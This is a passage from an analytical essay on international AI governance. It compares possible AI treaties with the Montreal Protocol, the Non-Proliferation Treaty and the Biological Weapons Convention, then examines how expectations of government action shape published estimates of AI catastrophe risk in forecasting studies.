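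Much of the rest leaves the signatories free to decide how much to do. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Everyone will comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, however weak those standards are. The signatories will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. The published texts differ on verification, which is among the urgent aims in the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version.

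CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also names no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. In the earlier game between two developers, a promise of this kind does not change the reward for rushing. The declaration's main value may be that it gives the signatory governments an agreed list of measures to put into their own laws.

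### A treaty that was cheap to keep

Governments have sometimes gone much further than this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state eventually joined. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

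Compliance cost little compared with the danger. In the 1980s, the US government estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. It also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth more than $1 trillion to the United States even if no other country did the same. This is like a version of the two-developer game in which each player does better by being careful, whatever the other does. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could also hope to make money from the replacements.

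The treaty gave reluctant governments further reasons to join. Members couldn't trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and rich members paid developing countries' extra costs through a common fund. The first version required only that CFC production and use fall by half. Governments agreed to a full phase-out a few years later, as the science became clearer and substitutes improved.

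Countries report what they produce, import and export, and scientists can check independently because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where distant instruments can detect them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

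AI resembles this case in that a few companies make most advanced chips, so a coalition could refuse to supply countries that stayed outside a treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. But a safe refrigerant cools food about as well as a dangerous one, while AI developers have no safe substitute that does everything a more capable system would do. A secret training run also releases nothing that a distant instrument could identify, because it uses electricity and gives off heat like any other work in a data centre.

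Countries would give up the least by complying with rules that mainly protect themselves, such as requirements to better secure model weights. These rules could spread as limits on CFCs did. A halt would require the leading countries to give up the most.

### A treaty with inspectors

Supporters of strict AI rules most often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, as a precedent. It allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them for the time being, and nearly every other country promised never to acquire any. In return, those countries gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to pursue disarmament.

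President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, because some countries relied on an ally's weapons and others decided that a bomb wasn't worth the money. But it gave governments some assurance that their neighbours weren't building one. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991.

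Some countries gave up much more than others by complying. A country under American protection gave up little, while one with a hostile nuclear neighbour gave up what it might have considered its best defence. This helps explain why the countries that stayed out or left were mostly ones that felt threatened.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify compliance mainly by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium. If a plant should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 92, they know something is wrong. This method can miss undeclared activity. During the 1980s, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a large secret programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that countries can choose to accept. It gives inspectors more information and wider access, including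 to undeclared places.

A limit on large training runs could work in a similar way, with inspectors keeping accounts of chips instead of uranium, as Scher and colleagues propose. Stealing eight kilograms of plutonium leaves the store short by that amount, but a thief can copy a finished model's weights without removing the original, so counting wouldn't reveal the theft.

Inspectors of AI would also have less time. The atomic agency aims to discover the theft of weapons-ready material within about a month, because turning it into a bomb could take roughly that long. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run banned by MIRI's draft could take about 12 days on 1,000 hidden H100 chips. A monthly visit might come more than two weeks too late, so inspectors would need instruments that monitor the chips continuously.

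The largest difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons and restricted everyone else, who had not yet built any. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the United States and China continue while stopping other countries from catching up. It might reduce misuse and the number of competitors, but the two leaders would keep racing and power would become more concentrated. MIRI's draft would require much more of the two leaders, because they would have to stop their own most advanced work. The United States and the Soviet Union never signed the closest nuclear equivalent, a treaty under which they would have given up their bombs first.

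### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

The Soviet Union was one of those members, and one of the three governments that looked after the treaty. After signing, it secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments were suspicious but couldn't disprove this, and they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's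 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The leak at Sverdlovsk is also evidence against relying on a crisis to produce strong rules. This fatal accident at a secret weapons plant did not lead to a stronger treaty, because the government responsible controlled the evidence. An AI company or a military laboratory could likewise control the evidence after an accident if no outsider had the right to investigate.

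The United States gave up very little by complying. President Nixon had already ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet leaders apparently valued biological weapons more. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, countries that complied had no good way to prove it.

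The Biological Weapons Convention probably did some good. Hardly any government now claims a right to possess biological weapons, and most have apparently never tried to build them. But verification is difficult, because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a country can destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system that had taken years to negotiate, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. China has a similar objection to showing its model weights to outsiders.

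Research on better algorithms looks a good deal like biological research. It needs little special equipment, a small team can hide it, and the same discovery may help to build a medical system or a dangerous one. Large training runs are easier to find than a secret laboratory because they need so many chips and so much power. An AI treaty could therefore contain some rules that inspectors can check and others that they mostly can't:

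| Rule | What inspectors could check | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs | Chips, power and buildings | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Ban on research into better algorithms | Very little, apart from what people tell them | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Very little from outside | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Harm that reaches other countries | Conventions after Chernobyl |

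MIRI's draft needs both of the first two rules, so it would depend partly on the kind of promise that the Soviet Union broke.

### Catching cheats before cheating pays

A country may keep a treaty even without a fine if it would lose more from the treaty's collapse than it could gain by cheating. Suppose the two players in the earlier game are countries, and the payoffs are for one year. If both keep the treaty, each earns 5. A country that cheats in secret earns 7.5. Once the other finds out, the treaty collapses and both earn 4 from then on. If the country looks *H* years ahead and can hide its cheating for *t* years, cheating pays when

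7.5*t* + 4(*H* − *t*) > 5*H*,

or when *t* is greater than *H*/3.5.

A government that looks ten years ahead will therefore keep the treaty if it expects cheating to be discovered within about 2.9 years. If it thinks the race will be over in two years, that limit falls to about seven months. Belief that superintelligence is close makes a treaty more urgent but also makes cheating more tempting, because there is less future cooperation to lose. If a few months of cheating could give one country a permanent lead, the threat of ending the treaty afterwards wouldn't deter that country at all.

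These limits are short by historical standards. Scientists took about six years to report the rise in CFC-11, and the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for about 15 years. Cheating would be less attractive if it carried penalties, or if potential cheats believed the technology could kill them too.

Treaties also take time to come into force. The Montreal Protocol did so about 15 months after governments adopted it, the Non-Proliferation Treaty 20 months after it opened for signature, and the Biological Weapons Convention almost three years after. An AI treaty that opened for signature at the end of 2027 and took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would come into force in late summer 2029. Erdil and Kokotajlo both saw a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion before then.

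Governments can act much faster alone, but they can reverse what they do just as fast. The US export controls kept Anthropic's models from the public for less than three weeks. Biden's order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months. Laws usually take longer to pass and repeal, though companies and governments can weaken them before they pass. Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, lobbied successfully to soften the AI Act's requirements for the models behind chatbots.

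An AI treaty would also have to change as the technology did. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that is strict today could be far too loose in five years. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority of members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without new ratification. MIRI's draft would instead require the United States and China to agree on nearly every decision, so either could block a lower limit.

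## How expected government action enters an estimate of catastrophe

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to guess whether governments will overcome obstacles like these. Most people report a single figure without stating that guess, so readers can't tell how much of the figure depends on the technology and how much on politics.

### One figure made from three

Take one policy, such as a licensing law, and let *q* be the chance that governments adopt and enforce it in time. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is a weighted average:

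P(catastrophe) = *q* × (risk with the policy) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without the policy).

Here *q* is the forecaster's policy expectation. If the law's adoption would tell her nothing new about how dangerous AI is, the difference between the two risks is her view of policy efficacy. Three people might fill in the formula like this:

| | Chance of the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it | Overall estimate |
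|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Ben** | Any | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Cleo** | 10% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |

Ana's estimate is 10% because she sees an 80% chance that the law passes, which would leave a 5% risk, and a 20% chance that it doesn't, which would leave a 30% risk. Ben also gives 10% overall, so a survey that asked only for that figure would record that they agreed. But Ana thinks the law would remove five-sixths of the risk, while Ben thinks it would have no effect. Cleo agrees completely with Ana about AI and about what the law would do, but gives an estimate nearly three times as high because Cleo thinks politicians are less likely to pass it.

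Someone who knew both Ana's overall estimate and her *q* could infer little about how effective she thinks the law would be. If she gives the law an 80% chance of passing and her overall estimate is 10%, she might expect no risk with the law and a 50% risk without it. She might also expect a 12.5% risk with the law and none without it, which would mean she thinks the law would cause all of the risk.

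People's reactions to political news are more revealing. If the law passed tomorrow, Ana's and Cleo's estimates would fall to 5%, while Ben's would stay at 10%. If legislators rejected it for good, Ana and Cleo would both say 30%. For smaller changes, the estimate moves by the change in *q* times the difference between the risk with the law and the risk without it. If Ana's *q* fell from 80% to 70%, her estimate would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

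Few published estimates state what response to the risks they assume. One that does is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six from all causes and about one in ten from AI that doesn't share human aims. These figures allow for the substantial efforts Ord expects people to make as the risks grow, and he would have given much higher ones otherwise. He compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before anyone pulls the trigger, so his overall figure without the expected response would be about one in three. The comparison covers all the risks together and doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

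### Counting the same policy twice

Confusion about what an estimate already includes can lead to bad decisions. A minister who reads Ana's 10% and hears that the law would remove five-sixths of the risk might multiply 10% by one-sixth and conclude that the law would leave a risk of 1.7%. That counts the law twice, because Ana had already lowered her figure on the assumption that the law would probably pass. The correct figure is 5%.

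An opponent of the law makes a related mistake if he argues that a 10% risk is too low to justify it. Ana's estimate is that low because she expects the law to pass. If the argument persuades the legislature to reject the law, her estimate would rise to 30%.

Averages can hide the problem. Suppose two survey respondents both hold Ana's views, but one reports the overall estimate of 10% and the other assumes the question is about present policies and reports 30%. The researchers will find a mean of 20% and a wide disagreement, even though the respondents differ only in how they interpreted the question.

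In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the business-as-usual scenario excluded new measures against AI risks, while a forecast in the forecasting tournaments includes whatever response the forecaster expects. This could explain some of the gap between the study and the tournaments, in addition to the differences in definition.

### What moved the estimates in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment that provides the clearest evidence that expectations about governments affect people's risk estimates. The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4.

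Eleven participants were "concerned" about AI. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence about opinion in general.

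Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The median time spent on the project was 31 hours for concerned participants and 80 hours for sceptics. Both groups learned to summarise the other side's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

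Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public. Two sceptics also mentioned regulation:

| Group | Before | After | Reason involving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made a coordinated slowdown more likely |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
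| Concerned | 21% | 18% | The first estimate had largely left out regulation |
| Sceptic | 3% | 2% | Restrictions on open-source work might make the technology stagnate |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | People might come to depend on AI too much to regulate it |

Policy was only part of the reason for the first participant and both sceptics. Still, the three concerned participants account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which their group's estimates fell in total. But 30 of those 38 points come from one person, whose estimate fell from 60% to 30%.

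The medians depend on even fewer people. The median of eleven estimates is the sixth highest, and the same concerned participant held that place before and after. The concerned group's median therefore fell from 25% to 20% because one person reacted to how seriously others were taking AI. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% is the estimate of the participant who had become less confident that people would regulate AI. Expectations about policy thus contributed to both changes in the medians, in opposite directions.

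The change from 21% to 18% is the easiest to analyse, because that participant's original estimate left out regulation. By the averaging formula, the fall of one-seventh should equal the chance of effective regulation multiplied by the share of the risk it would remove. A 50% chance of rules that remove 29% of the risk would fit, and so would a 25% chance of rules that remove 57%. The participant gave neither figure, so even in this case we can't tell how much of the risk they thought effective regulation would remove.

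The participant who moved from 25% to 20% wrote that their expectations of the response had already been "fairly high", and lowered the estimate only because events exceeded them. A consistent forecaster should react this way, because good news she fully expected is already in her estimate. One sceptic applied the same rule to bad news. This person saw perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and so raised it tenfold at once.

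The rule also applies to bad news, so anyone who lowered an estimate of catastrophe in May 2023 because American regulation looked likely had a reason to raise it in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety.

An estimate could fall without the participant becoming more hopeful. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which didn't count as a catastrophe in the study. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the focus on extinction could be misleading for this reason, and that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI.

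### What participants expected particular policies to do

The researchers also asked about events that might happen by 2030. Participants gave the chance of each event and the risk of an existential catastrophe if it happened. These are the medians for four policy questions:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
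|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 36% | 18% / 28% | 50% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| US government requires tests before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| International standards body includes the US and China | 25% | 17% / 22% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |

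Nobody gave the risk "if not" directly. The researchers worked it out by rearranging the averaging formula:

risk without the event = (overall estimate − *q* × risk with the event) / (1 − *q*).

The calculation can also show that a person's answers contradict each other. For example, an 80% chance of a law and a 15% risk with the law already imply an overall risk of at least 12%, so the person can't also give an overall risk of 10%. The researchers asked people to revise such answers, and after that discarded only six of 647 sets of answers for this reason.

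The concerned group associated a pause with by far the largest fall in risk but thought it very unlikely. Compulsory testing, which they thought likely, made no difference to their median estimate. Nobody could have inferred either result from the group's median estimate of about 20% alone.

But people's policy expectations were unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that at least four of the twelve proposed policies would be in force by 2030. The researchers later asked about at least five policies and recommended about an hour's thought. The median was then 50%, even though five policies are harder to achieve than four. For someone with Ana's view of the licensing law, raising *q* from 15% to 50% would lower the overall estimate from 26% to 17.5%.

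Many concerned participants said that particular policies would barely change their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of policy news. Rosenberg and colleagues call this an apparent inconsistency. It is a reason to distrust people's predictions of how a future law would affect their own views.

### How much of the disagreement is about governments

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement between the groups: how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond.

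The disagreement about society's response shows up in a survey of long-term outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 4%, that by 2100 people would have built AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking but not widely deployed it, because of coordinated decisions, cost or some other reason. One sceptic wrote that experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails". Another said that the main disagreement was over humans' collective instinct for self-preservation, and that the concerned group underestimated it. This resembles Barnett's argument that people will demand rules once the dangers become visible.

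Expected policy can't explain most of the gap, though. Suppose the concerned group's 20% assumed no new policy, while the sceptics were certain of policies that would remove 90% of the risk. Those policies would lower the concerned estimate to 2%, still about 17 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The rest of the gap would have to come from beliefs about AI itself or about how quickly the world changes.

Timing seems to matter a great deal to estimates of catastrophe. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptical group's was 2450. The groups gave similar chances to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.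 The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptical group at 30%. A slower transition also gives governments more time to respond, so beliefs about timing are hard to separate from beliefs about policy.

The groups also reasoned differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants tended to start from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. One concerned participant observed that sceptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the chances of everything that must go right for humanity to survive.

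An estimate of extinction risk can reverse depending on whether the forecaster lists conditions for disaster or conditions for survival. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Government action fits either calculation, since a sceptic can add its failure to the conditions for disaster and a concerned forecaster can add its success to the conditions for survival.

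Each group also gave great weight to its own peers. The concerned median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, and would be 32% if they didn't. The sceptical median would be 0.10% in both cases. The sceptics would move to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, and to 0.02% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for this weight is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when important new evidence appears. Peers could also influence views on policy, which would make them a common cause of those views and of risk estimates.

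Large differences in risk estimates need not lead to different policies. A sceptic whom the researchers call Blake put the chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1.5%. The group medians were 1% and 32%. Blake wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance as they would to a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

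That is sensible for precautions with little downside, but not for every policy. With eight billion people alive, a disaster of this size would kill 4.8 billion. A measure that halved the risk would prevent 24 million expected deaths if the risk were 1%, and 600 million if it were 25%. If the measure also delayed medicines that would have saved 100 million people, it would be worth adopting only at the higher estimate. Blake's remark is therefore a better argument for reporting rules than for a halt lasting decades.

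### Forecasts that prompt action

A forecast can also change the policy it depends on. In May 2023 many leading figures in AI signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The participant who went from 60% to 30% described this statement as the high point of the shift in public attitudes, and saw the warning as a reason to think the risk was smaller.

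An alarming forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicted is self-defeating. Suppose that the risk is 5% with a law and 30% without it, as Ana believes, and that legislators pay attention to one famous forecaster. The chance that they pass the law is three times whatever risk she publishes. If she publishes 30%, the law has a 90% chance of passing and the actual risk is only 7.5%. If she publishes 10%, the law has a 30% chance and the actual risk is 22.5%. Her estimate *f* stays accurate after publication only if

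*f* = 3*f* × 5% + (1 − 3*f*) × 30%,

which gives *f* of about 17%.

The example shows that a forecaster who allows for her own influence can sometimes still publish an accurate estimate. But publishing the accurate estimate, 17%, leaves more than twice as much danger as publishing 30%. A forecaster who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but if people found out, she would lose credibility and legislators might ignore her next warning.

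Past warnings are hard to judge for the same reason. Blake listed the Y2K bug among the fears that had not come true. Programmers had warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations, and little went wrong. The repairs probably prevented many failures, although countries that did much less also had few serious problems.

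A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the parts of her estimate separately. If she says that the risk is 5% with the law and 30% without it, those figures remain correct however legislators react, and only her estimate of *q* becomes out of date.

### Why a good treaty can look harmful

Separate figures solve the problem only if they measure the policy's effect. A conditional forecast can instead measure what the policy's adoption reveals about the world, as the treaty example in the first section showed. Another example shows that the distortion can be large and can go in either direction.

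Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. In 500 of them AI is dangerous, and in the other 500 it is fairly safe. A treaty halves the risk in both kinds of world, but governments are much more likely to agree on one when AI is dangerous:

| | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a treaty** | 60% | 10% |
| **Risk without a treaty** | 40% | 2% |
| **Risk with a treaty** | 20% | 1% |

Governments sign a treaty in 350 worlds, 300 dangerous and 50 safe. On average, catastrophe follows in 60 of the dangerous worlds and 0.5 of the safe ones, so the risk given a treaty is 60.5 out of 350, or about 17%. Governments sign no treaty in the other 650 worlds, 200 dangerous and 450 safe. Catastrophe follows in 80 of those dangerous worlds and nine of the safe ones, so the risk given no treaty is 89 out of 650, or about 14%.

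A treaty lowers the risk by 10.5 percentage points, from 21% if none of the 1,000 worlds had one to 10.5% if all of them did. Yet the risk is more than three points higher in the worlds with a treaty than in those without one, because 86% of the worlds with a treaty are dangerous, compared with 31% of the others.

The averaging formula still gives the correct overall risk of about 15%. Only the difference between its two risks misleads.

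The distortion can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Treaties might be more common in safe worlds, perhaps because slow progress gives diplomats more time or because capable governments both sign treaties and handle other dangers well. If governments signed in 10% of the dangerous worlds and 60% of the safe ones, the risk would be about 4% given a treaty and 28% given none. The treaty would seem to lower the risk by nearly 25 percentage points, more than twice its real effect.

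The policy figures from the 2023 study could overstate or understate the policies' effects. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took into account what an event would reveal about the world in 2030, so they don't interpret the answers as judgments of the policies. The concerned group put the risk at 9% after a pause and 22% without one, but part of that difference may reflect the belief that a world able to agree on a pause would be safer anyway. Compulsory testing made no difference to the estimates, perhaps because participants thought it useless, or because its benefits were offset by the bad news that governments had found it necessary.

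### What a warning shot does to the estimate

Warning shots raise the same difficulty, because they are evidence of danger but may also cause governments to act. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

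One question in *Conditional Trees* was about AI systems taking away people's rights or access to services by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The experts judged extinction more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 summary of the study, a reader asked why, since such an event might also lead politicians and the public to take the risk more seriously.

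Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so nobody should read much into a single result. She added that the experts might not expect this type of event to provoke a useful response, or might think it especially hard to recover from. The researchers had also calculated the group's final probabilities instead of asking for them. Because different experts had answered different questions, the researchers multiplied the whole group's average estimate of 17% by the average factor by which the event changed the estimates of those who answered.

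Morris pointed out that the concerned group in the 2023 study, which overlapped substantially with these experts, went the other way on "escalating warning shots". This meant two AI-caused disasters within three years. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion in damage, and the second had to be ten times as large by either measure. But the concerned group's answer depended on how long they thought about it:

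| Group and time spent | Risk if the warning shots happen | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, about 10 minutes | 37% | 23% |
| Concerned, about an hour | 17% | 23% |
| Sceptics, about 10 minutes | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Sceptics, about an hour | 1.3% | 0.10% |

With more time, the concerned group's median answer changed from implying that the disasters were bad news to implying that they were good news. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median describes the group poorly. The sceptics treated the disasters as bad news both times, which makes sense for people who had expected AI to be weak or well controlled by 2030.

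Much of the variation could come from different expectations about governments. Two people might both put the risk at 25% today and agree that after a warning shot it would be 15% if governments adopted strong rules and 40% if they didn't. If one thinks strong rules would have a 40% chance after a warning shot, her estimate would rise to 30%. If the other thinks the chance would be 80%, his would fall to 20%. They would disagree about whether a warning shot was good news only because they differ on how governments would respond.

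The Conditional Trees study suggests that the response to an AI disaster matters. Eight superforecasters forecast its questions. In a comparison with popular forecasting questions, the study question they found most informative combined large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and because the question combines the deaths with the failed response, their answers don't show how much each contributed to their worry.

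### Better questions

Researchers could learn much more from a survey by adding a few questions. They could ask how likely a policy is and how high the risk would be with and without it, then check the three answers against the overall estimate. That would be enough to distinguish Ana, Ben and Cleo. They should specify who adopts the policy, when it takes effect and how strict enforcement is, to avoid the vagueness of the Delphi study's scenario.

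To find out what the policy itself would do, researchers could ask participants to imagine that it came into force for a reason unrelated to AI. For example, two governments might settle a trade dispute by tossing a coin, with an AI treaty as one of the possible outcomes. Participants would learn nothing from the coin toss about how dangerous AI was. In the example of the 1,000 worlds, a forecaster would answer 10.5% with the treaty and 21% without it, and the difference would be the treaty's real effect.

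People may find such an artificial question hard to answer. Researchers could instead ask for the risk with and without a treaty, first assuming that AI systems routinely resist correction and then assuming that they rarely do. They could also ask how likely each situation is, and how likely a treaty is in each. The answers would separate the treaty's effect on risk from what its adoption reveals about the technology, at least as far as these two situations capture the differences that matter. For warning shots, researchers could ask separately about disasters that lead to strong rules within two years and disasters that don't.

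McCaslin and colleagues propose a further step called risk mitigation forecasts. After identifying the most important dangers, researchers would ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost. This would directly measure opinions about how well policies work, whereas the Conditional Trees interviews didn't require the links between events to be causal.

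These answers would be hard to verify even if the questions were better worded. Most of the 2023 study's questions concern events by 2030, so researchers will be able to check who predicted the policies correctly and whether participants changed their estimates as they had said they would. But researchers won't be able to observe what would have happened under the policies that governments rejected. Forecasters could still earn some trust by predicting smaller, measurable effects, such as how many more incidents companies report after a law requires reporting.

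## Whether shared beliefs lie behind both kinds of opinion

Even well-worded questions don't explain why people who fear an AI catastrophe so often also want strict rules. They may want rules because they fear a catastrophe, or their attitude to rules may have influenced their fear. Both opinions may also come from some other belief about AI, governments or the world in general.

### Four explanations for one pattern

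A link between risk estimates and views on governance could arise in four ways:

- **High risk leads people to want rules.** A programmer decides that AI might kill everyone, and for that reason starts to support a licensing law.
- **Expected rules lower the estimate.** An official thinks that governments will soon license AI, and so puts the risk at 3% instead of 10%.
- **Dislike of rules lowers the estimate.** An investor who hates regulation sees that admitting the danger would strengthen the case for it, and finds reasons to doubt the danger.
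- **A common cause shapes both.** A researcher expects very fast progress. This leads her to give a high estimate and, separately, to want strict rules.

The official's view of governance is a policy expectation, while the other three cases concern policy support. A survey that measures only whether people want rules will therefore miss the official's reasoning.

The programmer, the investor and the researcher would all produce the same survey pattern, in which people with high risk estimates support rules more often than people with low ones, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right. All four explanations could also be true, each for different people or for one person at different times.

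### High estimates without support for rules

Someone with a high estimate of the risk can also oppose a law meant to reduce it. Support for a law should depend on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose Dana puts the risk at 90% without a law and 89% with it, while Eli puts it at 5% without the law and 1% with it. Eli has the lower estimate but expects a reduction four times as large. Dana may think the law isn't worth the trouble because she has little hope that any law would work.

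Alarm about AI risk and despair about governance can offset each other in a survey. Suppose 50 people give high risk estimates. Thirty of them support strict rules because they are alarmed, and 20 don't because they think rules are useless. Of another 50 people with low estimates, 30 support rules as an easy precaution. Support is 60% in both groups, so the survey finds no link between risk estimates and support for rules, even though the 30 supporters with high estimates want rules only because of the risk.

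### A link without any influence

The opposite mistake is to see influence where there is none. Imagine 100 people, half of whom expect rapid AI progress. In that half, 80% give a high risk estimate and, independently, 80% favour strict rules. In the other half, each share is 20%. The numbers of people are:

| | High estimate, favour rules | High estimate, don't favour | Low estimate, favour rules | Low estimate, don't favour |
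|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expect rapid progress** | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| **Don't expect it** | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| **Everyone** | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

Of the 50 people with high risk estimates, 34 (68%) favour strict rules, compared with 16 (32%) of the 50 with low estimates. Yet neither opinion affects the other. Among those who expect rapid progress, 80% favour strict rules whether their risk estimate is high or low.

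A campaigner who saw only the bottom row might try to win support for rules by raising people's risk estimates. In this example, that would fail unless the campaign also changed people's expectations about AI progress.

A researcher who suspected the common cause could compare people with the same expectations about progress. The link would disappear, but only if the survey measured those expectations well. Suppose a vague question puts one person in five from each half into the wrong group. Among those recorded as expecting rapid progress, about 76% of people with high estimates favour rules, against 50% of people with low ones. The gap has shrunk from 36 percentage points to 26, and a researcher could easily mistake the remaining gap for a real effect of one opinion on the other.

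### How much the speed of progress matters

There is good evidence that beliefs about speed affect estimates of catastrophe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasts about restrictions on model releases came up earlier, asks the same people for new forecasts every month. It began with 339 experts, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

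| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who agree about everything except speed could therefore differ by a factor of five in their risk estimates for the century. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Even if one group had been certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, a factor of five would leave most of that gap unexplained. The two studies defined catastrophe differently, so the comparison is rough.

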